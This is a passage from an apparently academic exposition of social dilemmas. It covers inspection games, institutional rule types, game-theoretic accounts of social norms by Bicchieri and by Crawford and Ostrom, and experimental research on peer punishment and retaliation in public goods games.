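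All this assumes that the inspector gains nothing from the fine. If he keeps it, a catch is worth *b* + *f* to him and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*b* + *f*). In the numerical example, the rate falls to about 7 percent with a fine of 10 and 4 percent with a fine of 20. Higher fines therefore deter violations after all, because they give the inspector a reason to keep looking. However, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) warn in *Promoting Cooperation* that monitors who keep a share of the fines may punish too much.

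### Committing to an inspection rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection concerns who moves first. If the authority announces an inspection rate of 21 percent and sticks to it, a fine of 10 gives an expected penalty of 2.1. This is more than the player gains by refusing, so she contributes. With a fine of 20, a rate just above 10 percent is enough. Becker's model applies to an authority that can commit itself in this way, because the detection rate is then a policy and a higher fine makes deterrence cheaper. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

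Keeping the commitment is harder than announcing it. When everyone complies, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector is always tempted to skip the next one. Players also have to believe the announcement. A city can publish its fines, but drivers learn about patrols mainly by encountering them.

The authority must also value compliance more than catching violators. An inspector with the payoffs above, who loses nothing when a violation goes unpunished, would do best to commit to inspecting just under 20 percent of the time. The player would then always violate, and the inspector would earn 3 on nearly a fifth of the player's decisions. Suppose that each violation also harms the public, which lowers the authority's payoff by 1. The authority then prefers to deter violations, because its average payoff is about -0.2 if it deters them and about -0.4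 if it allows them. But if a catch is worth 10 instead of 4, allowing violations yields about 0.8, so the authority prefers to allow them.

A larger reward for enforcement makes things worse in this example. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, similarly found that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations when the inspector moves first. Commitment therefore restores the fine's deterrent effect only when the authority's own payoffs favor compliance.

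### What people do in inspection games

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the theory with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a knowledge quiz and then became either potential thieves or inspectors for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly formed groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors.

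Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Without inspectors this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because stealing gains a player 5 points whatever the other does, but if both steal, each ends up 5 points worse off. Each inspector watched one of the two. Inspectors lost 5 points for each inspection and received 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points for fifteen rounds and 25 points for the other fifteen, with the order reversed in half of the experiment.

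| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted inspection rate | 83% | 20% |
| Predicted theft rate | 50% | 50% |
| Observed inspection rate | Lower than predicted | Higher than predicted |
| Observed theft rate | Higher than predicted | Lower than predicted |

The higher fine reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, which the theory predicts would not change, and this effect was larger than the effect on inspections.

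Rauhut and Junker attribute the drop in theft to limited rationality, arguing that punishment deters crime because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes. They simulated players who misjudge how others behave and players whose decisions are partly random, and concluded that people show both failings. Risk aversion among the thieves can't explain the drop, because the theft rate in equilibrium depends only on the inspectors' payoffs. Risk aversion would change only how often inspectors need to inspect.

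The sociologist Heiko Rauhut also reported results from 196 participants in this kind of game. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), he fitted a learning model to the data, in which each player expects opponents to act as they have on average so far, and found that people learned only slowly. Fifteen rounds at each fine may therefore have been too few for inspectors to adjust fully. If so, part of the fall in theft might disappear with more experience.

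The theory also predicts that rewarding inspectors will reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with 200 participants. Stronger incentives reduced theft but also increased inspections. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the equilibrium requires, and also to their own, as Becker would expect.

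The inspectors in these experiments could only uncover thefts, and the rules fixed their rewards. Authorities with more discretion can do more good and more harm. Nosenzo and Sefton describe a 2009 experiment by van der Heijden and colleagues in which a team's output was either shared equally or divided by a leader. The leader could see what each member had contributed and could keep everything. Average contributions were 73 percent higher with a leader than with equal sharing, and earnings were 37 percent higher, but cooperation collapsed in teams whose leaders divided the output unfairly.

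### Rules that change more than payoffs

A fine changes only the payoff of a choice, but other formal rules can change who the players are, what choices they have or what they know. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005), a political scientist who studied how communities govern shared resources, sorts rules into seven types according to the part of the situation they affect.

| Type of rule | What it determines |
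|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist, such as user, guard or judge |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role, and how |
| Choice | What someone in a role must, may or must not do |
| Aggregation | How several people's decisions combine into one result |
| Information | Who may or must tell what to whom |
| Payoff | Which rewards and costs follow from which actions |
| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed |

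A fine is a payoff rule, but it does little without other types of rules. In the Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which Nosenzo and Sefton cite from Ostrom's earlier work, "detectives" patrolled the common land and collected fines from villagers who used it without permission. A position rule created the post of detective, and a payoff rule set the fines. Some villages also had a boundary rule under which all eligible men took turns as detective. A detective who also depends on the land has a reason to want villagers to comply, not just to catch those who don't. The inspector in the earlier example had no such reason.

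A choice rule forbids an option instead of charging for it. In Dawes's example of a pasture that supports ten bulls, such a rule would limit each of the ten herdsmen to one bull. Someone would still have to count the bulls, because a herdsman could add another if nobody checked.

Information rules matter most when players would cooperate if they knew more. A rule that makes one player choose first and in public can give players the assurance they need in the Stag Hunt, but it does not help by itself in the contribution game.

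An aggregation rule can solve the contribution game without a fine. Under one such rule, each player either makes a binding pledge or declines, and an authority collects the contributions only if both have pledged.

| | Other pledges | Other declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledges** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Declines** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by pledging if the other pledges, and does equally well either way if the other declines, so neither can lose by pledging. The rule has removed the two outcomes in which one player contributes and the other benefits without contributing.

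Requiring everyone's pledge is riskier in larger groups, because a single refusal blocks the scheme. In the four-player public goods game, full contribution gives each player 32 tokens, but one refusal out of spite or carelessness leaves all four with 20. If three pledges are enough, the scheme can survive one refusal, but one player can free ride. The three who pledge get 24 each, which is still more than the 20 they would get if the scheme collapsed, while the fourth stays out and gets 44.

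## How social norms change the value of outcomes

A fine changes material payoffs by leaving the driver with less money. A social norm can change what people do without changing material payoffs, by changing how much they value each outcome. If the residents of Eugene come to despise anyone who drives during a pollution alert, driving is still just as quick, but a driver may feel ashamed or dread meeting her neighbours.

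A social norm is a shared standard that people prefer to follow if they believe others will follow it and expect them to do the same. Like a fine, it solves a dilemma only if it changes utilities enough to overcome greed, fear or both. Accounts of norms differ over what causes this change and when it disappears.

### Given payoffs and effective payoffs

In 1978 the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out interdependence theory, which explains how people whose actions affect each other decide what to do. Each person starts with "given" payoffs, which Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) describe as gut-level, self-centred preferences. She then considers things like her partner's feelings or the long-term consequences, and acts on the resulting "effective" payoffs. Given payoffs can include a dislike of the task itself, but in a game played for money they are close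 to material payoffs.

Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, gives the example of a couple whose apartment needs cleaning. The man would be happiest (+8) if his partner did all of it and unhappiest (-6) if he did it all himself. She would be happiest (+5) if they both cleaned and unhappiest (-5) if neither did. Based only on his given payoffs, he would leave the work to her. If he also considers her feelings, he may agree to do a share, and she may suggest that he take the easier jobs. Kelley thought that a woman who sees her partner repeatedly put her wishes ahead of his own concludes that he cares about her, and may become more considerate in return.

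*The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) describes models in which a person turns given payoffs into effective ones by weighting her own outcome, the other's outcome and equality between them, so different weights can produce different games. If each player in the contribution game adds *w* times the other's payoff to her own, greed falls from 2 to 2 - 3*w* and fear from 1 to 1 - 4*w*. The game is Chicken when *w* is between a quarter and two thirds, as it was for the half-weight players described earlier. Contributing is dominant when *w* is above two thirds.

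A concern for equality lowers both players' utility when their payoffs differ. Suppose each player loses half a unit of utility for every unit of difference between the two payoffs. When only one player contributes, the payoffs are -1 and 4, so each player loses 2.5.

| Concern for equality | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -3.5, 1.5 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -3.5 | 0, 0 |

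This is a Stag Hunt. Being exploited is now so unpleasant that a player contributes only if she is at least 87.5 percent sure that the other player will.

Interdependence theory does not specify why people give weight to a partner's payoff. Someone may do so out of love, because a norm requires it, or because she is in a good mood. Chen (2024), in *Are there cross cultural differences in the transformation of motivation process*, points out that the theory also assumes everyone's first impulse in a conflict is self-centred. If some people's first impulse is to cooperate, their cooperation is no evidence that their motivation has been transformed. Borden surveyed 32 couples about doing various activities with and without their partners. He found strong evidence of transformation despite uncertainties in his measures, but he also thought that living together can change a person's initial tastes.

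### Pride, guilt and other people's opinions

In 1995, Ostrom and the political scientist Sue Crawford tied the change in payoffs more closely to norms in their "grammar of institutions", which they revised for Ostrom's 2005 book. The grammar sorts the shared statements that guide a group's behavior into three types.

| Type | Ostrom's example | Contribution game |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strategy | Whoever placed a phone call calls back if the line drops | Players contribute until one refuses, then stop |
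| Norm | Microwave users must clean up their own mess | Players must contribute |
| Rule | Villagers must not let animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine | Players must contribute, or else pay 3 |

Shared strategies, norms and rules all state who acts, what they do and when. A norm adds "must", "must not" or "may", and a rule also adds a consequence for disobeying. Any formal rule needs an enforcer, but Crawford and Ostrom also require the group to decide on the consequence collectively and assign someone to watch for violations.

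A shared strategy is one of Kollock's strategic solutions, so it leaves the payoffs of each round alone. The "must" in a norm, by contrast, enters the payoffs directly. Crawford and Ostrom represent it with "delta" terms, which add the rewards of obeying and subtract the costs of disobeying. Both can be internal (pride and guilt) or external (approval and disapproval). So a player's utility is:

- if she contributes, her material payoff + pride + approval
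- if she refuses, her material payoff - guilt - disapproval

The four terms together work like a fine, so in the contribution game their sum must exceed 2 to make contributing dominant. Suppose pride is worth 0.5, guilt 0.7, approval 0.5 and disapproval 0.8. The total of 2.5 is enough if everyone's choice is public. If nobody can see who contributed, only pride and guilt remain. Their sum of 1.2 removes fear but not greed, which makes the game Chicken. Contributing is dominant if the chance that others find out is above about 62 percent.

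Someone therefore has to look for violations, and Crawford and Ostrom model a monitor who has no moral commitment to the job, such as a freelance reporter who bears the expense of investigating and earns a reward for exposing a violation. If pride and guilt outweigh the gain from refusing, everybody cooperates and the reporter has nothing to find. If all four terms together fall short of that gain, everybody refuses. In between, the result is the same as in the inspection game: both sides randomize if the reporter's reward exceeds the expense, and otherwise everybody refuses.

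Crawford and Ostrom warn that even a norm resting on strong internal feelings is fragile. It may last in a small, stable community, but a few violations by newcomers who don't share it can set off a cascade. This is hard to explain with fixed delta terms, because a player whose guilt outweighs her gain from refusing to contribute should keep contributing whatever the newcomers do. The cascade makes sense only if people feel less bound by a norm when they see others break it.

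### Norms that depend on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made this dependence part of the definition of a social norm. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, a norm exists in a population if enough people know that a rule applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- **Empirical expectations:** they believe that enough others follow the rule.
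- **Normative expectations:** they believe that enough others think they ought to follow it. Some people must also believe that those others may reward or punish them.

If either condition fails for a person, she goes back to pursuing her own interest. This separates social norms from habits and moral convictions. People in Pittsburgh would keep wearing coats in winter even if everyone else stopped, and most people would refuse to kill even if others killed.

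Under this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody is seen obeying it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. They mended leaking roofs at night because a neighbour who saw the work might offer help they would later have to return.

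Suppose such a norm requires each player in the contribution game to contribute if the other does. A player who refuses while the other contributes loses utility worth 3, but the money payoffs stay the same.

| Norm with a cost of 3 | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -1, 1 |
| **Does not** | 1, -1 | 0, 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. If a player thinks that the other will contribute with probability *p*, contributing is worth 2*p* - (1 - *p*), or 3*p* - 1, and refusing is worth *p*. She contributes if 3*p* - 1 > *p*, or *p* > 1/2. The earlier fine for refusing alone also produced a Stag Hunt, but here nobody has to collect a fine.

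Bicchieri describes this as a norm turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game, in which each player mainly wants to match the other. (A later section discusses the objection that a game with these utilities was never a Prisoner's Dilemma.) She ranks exploiting a cooperator below mutual refusal for norm followers. In the contribution game, the norm would have to lower the value of exploiting a cooperator by more than 4 to produce that ranking.

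The cost of 3 is also the amount that the contributor loses when the other player breaks the norm, since she gets -1 instead of 2. Bicchieri's utility function uses this loss to measure how serious a violation is:

*U*ᵢ(*s*) = πᵢ(*s*) - *k*ᵢ × max max {πₘ(*N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ), *s*₋ⱼ) - πₘ(*s*), 0}

*s* is the set of choices the players make, and πᵢ(*s*) is player *i*'s material payoff. Player *j* breaks the norm, *s*₋ⱼ is what everyone except *j* does, and *N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires *j* to do in response. The expression in braces is the amount that another player *m* loses because *j* broke the norm, or zero if *m* loses nothing. The first "max" covers cases in which the norm applies to several players at once, and the second picks out the player who loses most. *k*ᵢ measures how sensitive player *i* is to the norm, and a player with a *k* of 0 cares only about her material payoff.

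For a player who refuses while the other contributes, this gives 4 - 3*k*. That is less than the 2 she gets from mutual contribution if *k* is above two thirds, and it equals 1, as in the table, if *k* is 1. Unlike the table, the function also lowers the utility of the victim, who dislikes seeing the norm broken. With a *k* of 1, the lone contributor gets -4 instead of -1, and a player needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will contribute before she does so herself. (Bicchieri puts the threshold in her numerical example at one half, but the utilities in her table imply five sevenths.) A strong norm can therefore make people more cautious about cooperating with strangers, because it lowers the utility of being let down as well as that of letting others down.

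Players usually can't see how sensitive others are to a norm. Bicchieri models a norm follower as someone who estimates the probability that the other player also follows the norm, cooperates if it is high enough, and lowers the estimate after someone refuses to cooperate. She uses this to explain why contributions in repeated public goods games often begin high and then collapse. On her account, players begin by following a familiar norm of cooperation, often without thinking about it, and abandon it when they notice others breaking it.

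### Compliance when nobody is watching

An older and simpler view is that people follow norms only because others will punish them if they don't. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, only others' approval and disapproval change the payoffs, and pride and guilt are zero. If so, compliance would disappear when nobody can tell who did what.

Bicchieri objects that people sometimes obey norms without any obvious incentive, including in one-round experiments with anonymous players. She distinguishes three motives for compliance: fear of punishment, the desire to please, and acceptance that others' expectations are reasonable. The first two don't have much force when nobody can observe the choice and one person's contribution makes little difference. For a norm to survive when choices are anonymous, enough people must have the third motive.

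Bicchieri argues that guilt can't be the basic reason for following a norm, because it is a sign that someone already accepts the norm. Her argument responds to a possible defense of the older view, in which guilt is a punishment people impose on themselves. She gives the example of someone who has met so many liars that he expects everyone to lie. If others still insist that he tell the truth, he is unlikely to feel guilty about lying to them, because he doesn't regard their demand as legitimate.

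When people follow a norm anonymously, their behavior is evidence against the claim that only outside sanctions matter, but it is weaker evidence about which inner motive they are acting on. Bicchieri stresses that people often follow norms automatically, so a laboratory player may be acting on a habit she learned where others could see and punish her. Bicchieri also does not deny that sanctions matter to many people. When a norm concerns private behavior, she expects some people to endorse it in public and break it in secret. The next section covers the punishments and rewards that group members give one another.

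### Norms and fixed preferences

The player with a concern for equality also faced a Stag Hunt, and she too contributes only if she is confident enough that the other player will. A norm follower and someone who dislikes unequal outcomes can therefore behave alike. But the dislike of unequal outcomes, which economists call inequity aversion, is a lasting taste, while a norm follower's ranking of outcomes depends on what she believes others do and approve of. If a norm follower learns that nobody in her group expects anyone to contribute, she no longer minds exploiting a contributor, whereas an inequity-averse player dislikes it as much as before.

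Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, note that some models of social preferences make a player's kindness depend on how kind she expects others to be. But the theorist decides in advance what counts as kind or fair, and assumes that all players agree. Since ideas of fairness vary between cultures and situations, Bicchieri and Sontuoso argue that a model of norms also has to include what players think others expect of them.

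Bicchieri suggests a test to separate norm followers from benevolent people. A player must choose between contributing while the other refuses and refusing while the other contributes. A benevolent person should prefer to contribute, as long as she doesn't lose too much, but a norm follower has no reason to make that sacrifice. However, the test is very strict in a symmetric game. In the contribution game, she gets -1 and the other player gets 4 if she contributes, and the payoffs are reversed if she refuses. Someone who cares only about the two payoffs would contribute only if she cared more about the other player than about herself.

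A more informative test is to hold every payoff constant and change what people consider appropriate. If behavior then changes, a fixed taste for particular payoffs can't explain the change. The test requires measuring norms separately from behavior.

### Measuring a norm

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) developed a way to measure social norms. They describe a situation and ask people to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A respondent earns money if her rating for a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in her session, so she has a reason to report what she thinks others will say, whatever her own opinion is. A shared norm gives respondents an obvious way to match their answers.

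Krupka and Weber asked 199 people to rate how socially appropriate each choice was in two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing, and the decider can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions. They converted the ratings to a scale from -1 to 1.

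| Final division (decider, stranger) | Mean rating, standard version | Mean rating, bully version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | -0.80 | -0.90 |
| $9, $1 | -0.64 | -0.83 |
| $8, $2 | -0.44 | -0.67 |
| $7, $3 | -0.16 | -0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | -0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Respondents judged it worse to take $1 from a stranger who has $5 than to give a stranger $4, although both actions leave the decider with $6 and the stranger with $4. Someone who cares only about the final division would behave the same whether the game involved giving or taking. Krupka and Weber assumed that a person's utility has two parts, which are added together: the value of the money, and the action's rating multiplied by how much the person cares about norms.

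This leads to two predictions. Moving from an equal split to $6 lowers the rating by 0.73 in the standard version and by 1.02 in the bully version, so more people should choose the equal split in the bully version. But moving from $6 to the full $10 lowers the rating by 0.94 in the standard version and by only 0.81 in the bully version, so among people who don't split equally, more should take everything in the bully version.

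Krupka and Weber then had other people play the two versions for real money. They also collected ratings for dictator games from other researchers' earlier experiments. The ratings accounted for most of the changes in behavior that had been puzzling in these games. Across experiments, people were willing to pay a fairly constant amount, roughly $5, to choose a socially appropriate action over an inappropriate one. If the same held in the contribution game with payoffs in dollars, that $5 would easily outweigh the $2 gain from exploiting a contributor, though people may weigh norms differently when the stakes are higher.

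Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found that the role made no difference. This suggests that people do not shade their ratings to suit their own position. A mean rating can hide disagreement, however. Giving away all $10 has a mean rating of 0.18, which looks neutral, but 43 percent of respondents called it very appropriate and 26 percent very inappropriate, so there is hardly a shared norm to measure.

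The dictator game isolates normative expectations because only one player makes a choice, and she doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. It therefore can't test Bicchieri's claim that people also need to expect others to comply. A study that Krupka and Weber describe comes closer to testing this claim, using the same method in a game with two workers and a firm. People considered it more appropriate for one worker to work hard when the other did too, so what people think someone ought to do can depend on what others are doing.

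### Norms that keep harmful behavior in place

These accounts don't require a norm to be good for the people who follow it. Suppose two people observe a custom that costs each of them 1 and benefits neither. Without a norm, both would drop it. But if anyone who drops the custom while the other observes it loses 3 in shame or reputation, each does better to keep observing it as long as the other does.

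| Costly custom | Other observes | Other drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Observes** | -1, -1 | -1, -3 |
| **Drops it** | -3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Each person now wants to do whatever the other does. The same mechanism that made mutual contribution possible has created a trap where there was no dilemma before. With these numbers, a person keeps up the custom if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will.

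Such a custom can survive even if everybody dislikes it. Bicchieri gives the example of a community where many women dislike wearing a veil and don't believe anyone ought to wear one. If each thinks enough others expect it of her, they all comply. Each may then take the others' compliance as a sign of deep religious conviction and conclude that she is the only one with doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri also cites evidence of such misjudgment from a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s. All those interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

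A norm that rests on such a mistake can collapse when people learn the truth. In the example above, if the two people learned that most people would gladly drop the custom, the chance of compliance they expect could fall below one third, and both would then drop it. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behavior may last especially long, because violations are hard to see, and then decay quickly once people learn how common they are.

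Other harmful norms persist because the people who follow them benefit at someone else's expense. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe a model by the economist George Akerlof in which a norm forbids employers to hire at reduced wages. Workers refuse to help train cheaper newcomers because they would lose their reputation among their colleagues. This norm solves a social dilemma for the existing workers, since each might gain by cooperating with the employer but all would suffer if wages fell. The norm harms the people who would have taken the lower-paid jobs. Telling the workers what their colleagues privately think would not end such a norm, because their colleagues do want it to continue.

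## Punishments and rewards given by group members

Group members often do more than disapprove of free riders. Colleagues may stop helping someone who shirks, and neighbours may refuse to lend her anything. The punishers act without orders from any authority, and they also lose something themselves, if only time or goodwill. Experimenters study such punishment by adding a stage to the public goods game in which players see what the others gave and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

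### One round with punishment

In the four-player game described earlier, each player has 20 tokens, and every token given pays 0.4 to each of the four. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) uses a common price for punishment, with a player spending 1 token to take 3 from someone else.

Suppose three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing. Each of the three then spends 2 tokens to punish the fourth, who loses 18 tokens in total.

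| | Each contributor | Free rider | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before punishment | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| After punishment | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| If all four had contributed | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| If nobody had contributed | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The free rider still ends the round ahead of the others, but she would have had 32 tokens if she had contributed. Keeping her tokens gained her 12, so the others can make free riding unprofitable by spending more than 4 tokens in total to punish her.

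The punishment costs the group 24 tokens in this round, and any benefit comes only in later rounds. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group's total rises from 116 to 128 per round, which makes up for the 24 tokens in two rounds. Without the punishment, the three contributors might also have lost patience and stopped giving. In that case the total would have fallen to 80, so the punishment gains the group 48 tokens in every later round. Whether punishment is worth its cost therefore depends on how many rounds remain and on what players would have done without it.

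Standard theory predicts that players who care only about their own tokens will never punish. In the last round, punishing costs tokens and can't influence anything later, so nobody punishes and everyone free rides, whatever happened before. This removes any reason to punish in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, note that threats could support full contribution in other Nash equilibria, but those threats are not credible because a self-interested player would not carry them out.

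### Punishment and contributions

Real players do punish. Most research on punishment follows an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, released as a working paper in 1999 and published in a journal in 2000. According to Nosenzo and Sefton, players in that experiment contributed about 25 percent of their tokens when they could not punish and 67 percent when they could. With punishment, contributions also stopped declining from round to round and in some cases rose almost to the maximum.

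Some of Fehr and Gächter's groups stayed together, while others changed members every round. Punishment raised contributions in both kinds of group. When groups change every round, a punisher is unlikely to benefit if a free rider reforms, because the free rider will be in a group with other people by then. They used the term "altruistic punishment" in the title of a second paper in 2002.

According to a summary by Sefton and colleagues, players in the groups that stayed together earned less with punishment than without it in the first round, but about 20 percent more by the last round. Sefton and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 1992, in which Ostrom and two colleagues let users of a shared resource sanction one another. Sanctions alone could lower the group's earnings once their cost was included, but they made the players' promises to one another more effective.

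Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, confirm that punishment usually raises cooperation. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, collected 187 effects from 76 papers. They measured each effect as the difference an incentive made to cooperation, divided by the standard deviation (how much cooperation varies). The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward, but the difference could be due to chance.

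Incentives worked better in these experiments when they cost the giver something. Balliet and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who pay to punish or reward others show that they care about the group and not just themselves. They had also expected people to respond better to fellow members than to an authority, but found no difference. Punishment was more effective in groups that stayed together than in one-round games or reshuffled groups.

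*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) analyzed 2,340 estimates of cooperation from six decades of research. Of the nine structural features it examined, sanctions and communication raised cooperation the most. The accompanying *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* also compares conditions within the same study, and reports an average effect of 0.60 for punishment (91 studies) and 0.46 for reward (only 20 studies).

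The effects vary widely around these averages. The 95 percent prediction interval for punishment, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, is -0.64 to 1.84. Adding punishment to a new game will probably increase cooperation, but could well leave it unchanged or reduce it.

Both meta-analyses measure cooperation, not earnings. Balliet and colleagues point out that an incentive can raise cooperation and still be inefficient, because monitoring people and applying the incentive are costly.

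### When punishment leaves a group better off

Experimenters have usually varied one or two features of the game and held the rest constant. Suppose one experiment finds that punishment is worthwhile in long games, and another finds that it fails in large groups. If the experiments also differ in many other ways, comparing them won't show which feature matters more, or whether length matters only in small groups.

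Alsobay and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Science* in 2026, varied 14 features at once.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Available or not |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length of the game | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Marginal per capita return | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the coins start | With the player (opt in) or in the fund (opt out) |
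| Chat between players | Available or not |
| Others' earnings | Visible or hidden |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders | Visible or hidden |
| Number of rounds | Known or unknown to the players |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Loss to the target per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 coins |
| Reward | Available or not |
| Gain to the recipient per coin spent on reward | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

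They tested 360 combinations of these features, in pairs that differed only in whether players could punish. The 7,100 participants, recruited online, made 147,618 decisions. The researchers first ran 320 combinations, generally once each, to look for patterns. They then ran 40 new combinations, 8 to 12 times each, to check whether the patterns held.

Such different games need a common scale for earnings. Dividing a group's earnings by the maximum would be misleading, because a group in which nobody gives gets half of the maximum if the multiplier is 2, but only a quarter if it is 4. The researchers therefore use "normalized efficiency", which is

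(group's earnings - earnings if nobody gives) / (earnings if everyone gives everything - earnings if nobody gives).

Both benchmarks, 80 and 128 tokens in the worked example, assume that nobody punishes or rewards. The group's normalized efficiency is 0.75 before the punishment, when it has 116 tokens, and 0.25 afterwards, when it has 92. A group scores below 0 if its members give nothing and still punish one another, and it can score above 1 if they give everything and also reward one another.

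Punishment raised contributions in both waves but lowered average efficiency.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share contributed, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Share contributed, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

If nobody punishes or rewards, a group's normalized efficiency equals the share it contributes, so a group that contributes 80 percent scores 0.80. In the first wave, groups that could punish contributed 80 percent but scored only 0.63, and most of the gap is presumably the cost of the punishments. The drop in efficiency was smaller in the second wave and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

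The estimated effect of punishment on efficiency varied widely between settings. In the first wave, punishment lowered efficiency by 44 percent in one cluster of similar settings (from 0.78 to 0.44) and raised it by 43 percent in another (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second wave, the effects ranged from a 44 percent loss to a 29 percent gain. These are the lowest and highest of 20 estimates in each wave, and chance probably exaggerated them. The researchers attribute only about a third of the variation between estimates to real differences between settings, and the rest to sampling error.

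To find out which features mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second wave's new settings. The model's squared error was about half that of always guessing the first-wave average. The researchers gave the same task to 53 social scientists and 500 laypeople. Each group's average forecast was barely better than the constant guess, and no individual beat the model.

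The researchers then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became.

| Feature shuffled | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Chat between players | 60% |
| Opt in or opt out | 18% |
| Length of the game | 11.5% |
| Availability of reward | 4.6% |
| Loss to the target per coin spent on punishment | About zero |

Chat consistently made punishment more beneficial. Alsobay and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that players may use chat to agree on how much each should give and who deserves punishment, which would reduce arbitrary punishment and stop several players from punishing the same person too heavily.

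Several other features helped only in certain combinations. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could chat, and the benefit was smaller if they could see one another's earnings. Starting with the coins in the fund made punishment more beneficial when players could withdraw any amount, but less beneficial when they had to withdraw all or nothing. A study that varied only the starting point could therefore have found either effect.

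The result for the strength of punishment is surprising, because Nosenzo and Sefton report that players generally cooperate more when each token spent on punishment takes more from the target. Both findings may hold, because stronger punishment can deter more free riding but also destroys more when players use it, so contributions may rise without any gain in efficiency. Alsobay and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may have fitted accidental patterns in the first wave's data on punishment strength.

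The researchers don't draw conclusions for policy. Abdullah Almaatouq, a co-author, warns in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a "large gap" between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run a similar experiment in the setting they care about. The participants came from only two online platforms, so the results don't show how much the effect of punishment differs between societies. A later section discusses this question.

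### Retaliation

The free rider in the worked example could not punish the three members who punished her. Suppose she can, at the same price, and spends 2 tokens on each of them.

| | Each contributor | Free rider | Group total | Normalized efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before punishment | 24 | 44 | 116 | 0.75 |
| After punishment | 22 | 26 | 92 | 0.25 |
| After retaliation | 16 | 20 | 68 | -0.25 |

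All three contributors now have less than the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Fear of retaliation can also do harm. In two earlier experiments cited by Kamei and Tabero, published in 2007 and 2008, it discouraged people from punishing, so punishment did less to promote cooperation.

Kamei and Tabero studied why people retaliate. At the University of York, 336 students played the four-player game for 15 rounds. In some groups each player was one person, and in others each player was a team of three who chatted for a minute before each decision. In half of the conditions, players could punish each other after seeing the contributions, and anyone punished could then punish the punishers.

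Contributions were somewhat higher in the conditions with punishment and retaliation, but the difference was not statistically significant for either individuals or teams. Players who had given less than the group average lost an average of 1.8 points from punishment, while the rest lost 0.4. People who had punished low contributors lost an average of 1.9 points from retaliation, compared with 2.6 for those who had punished others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

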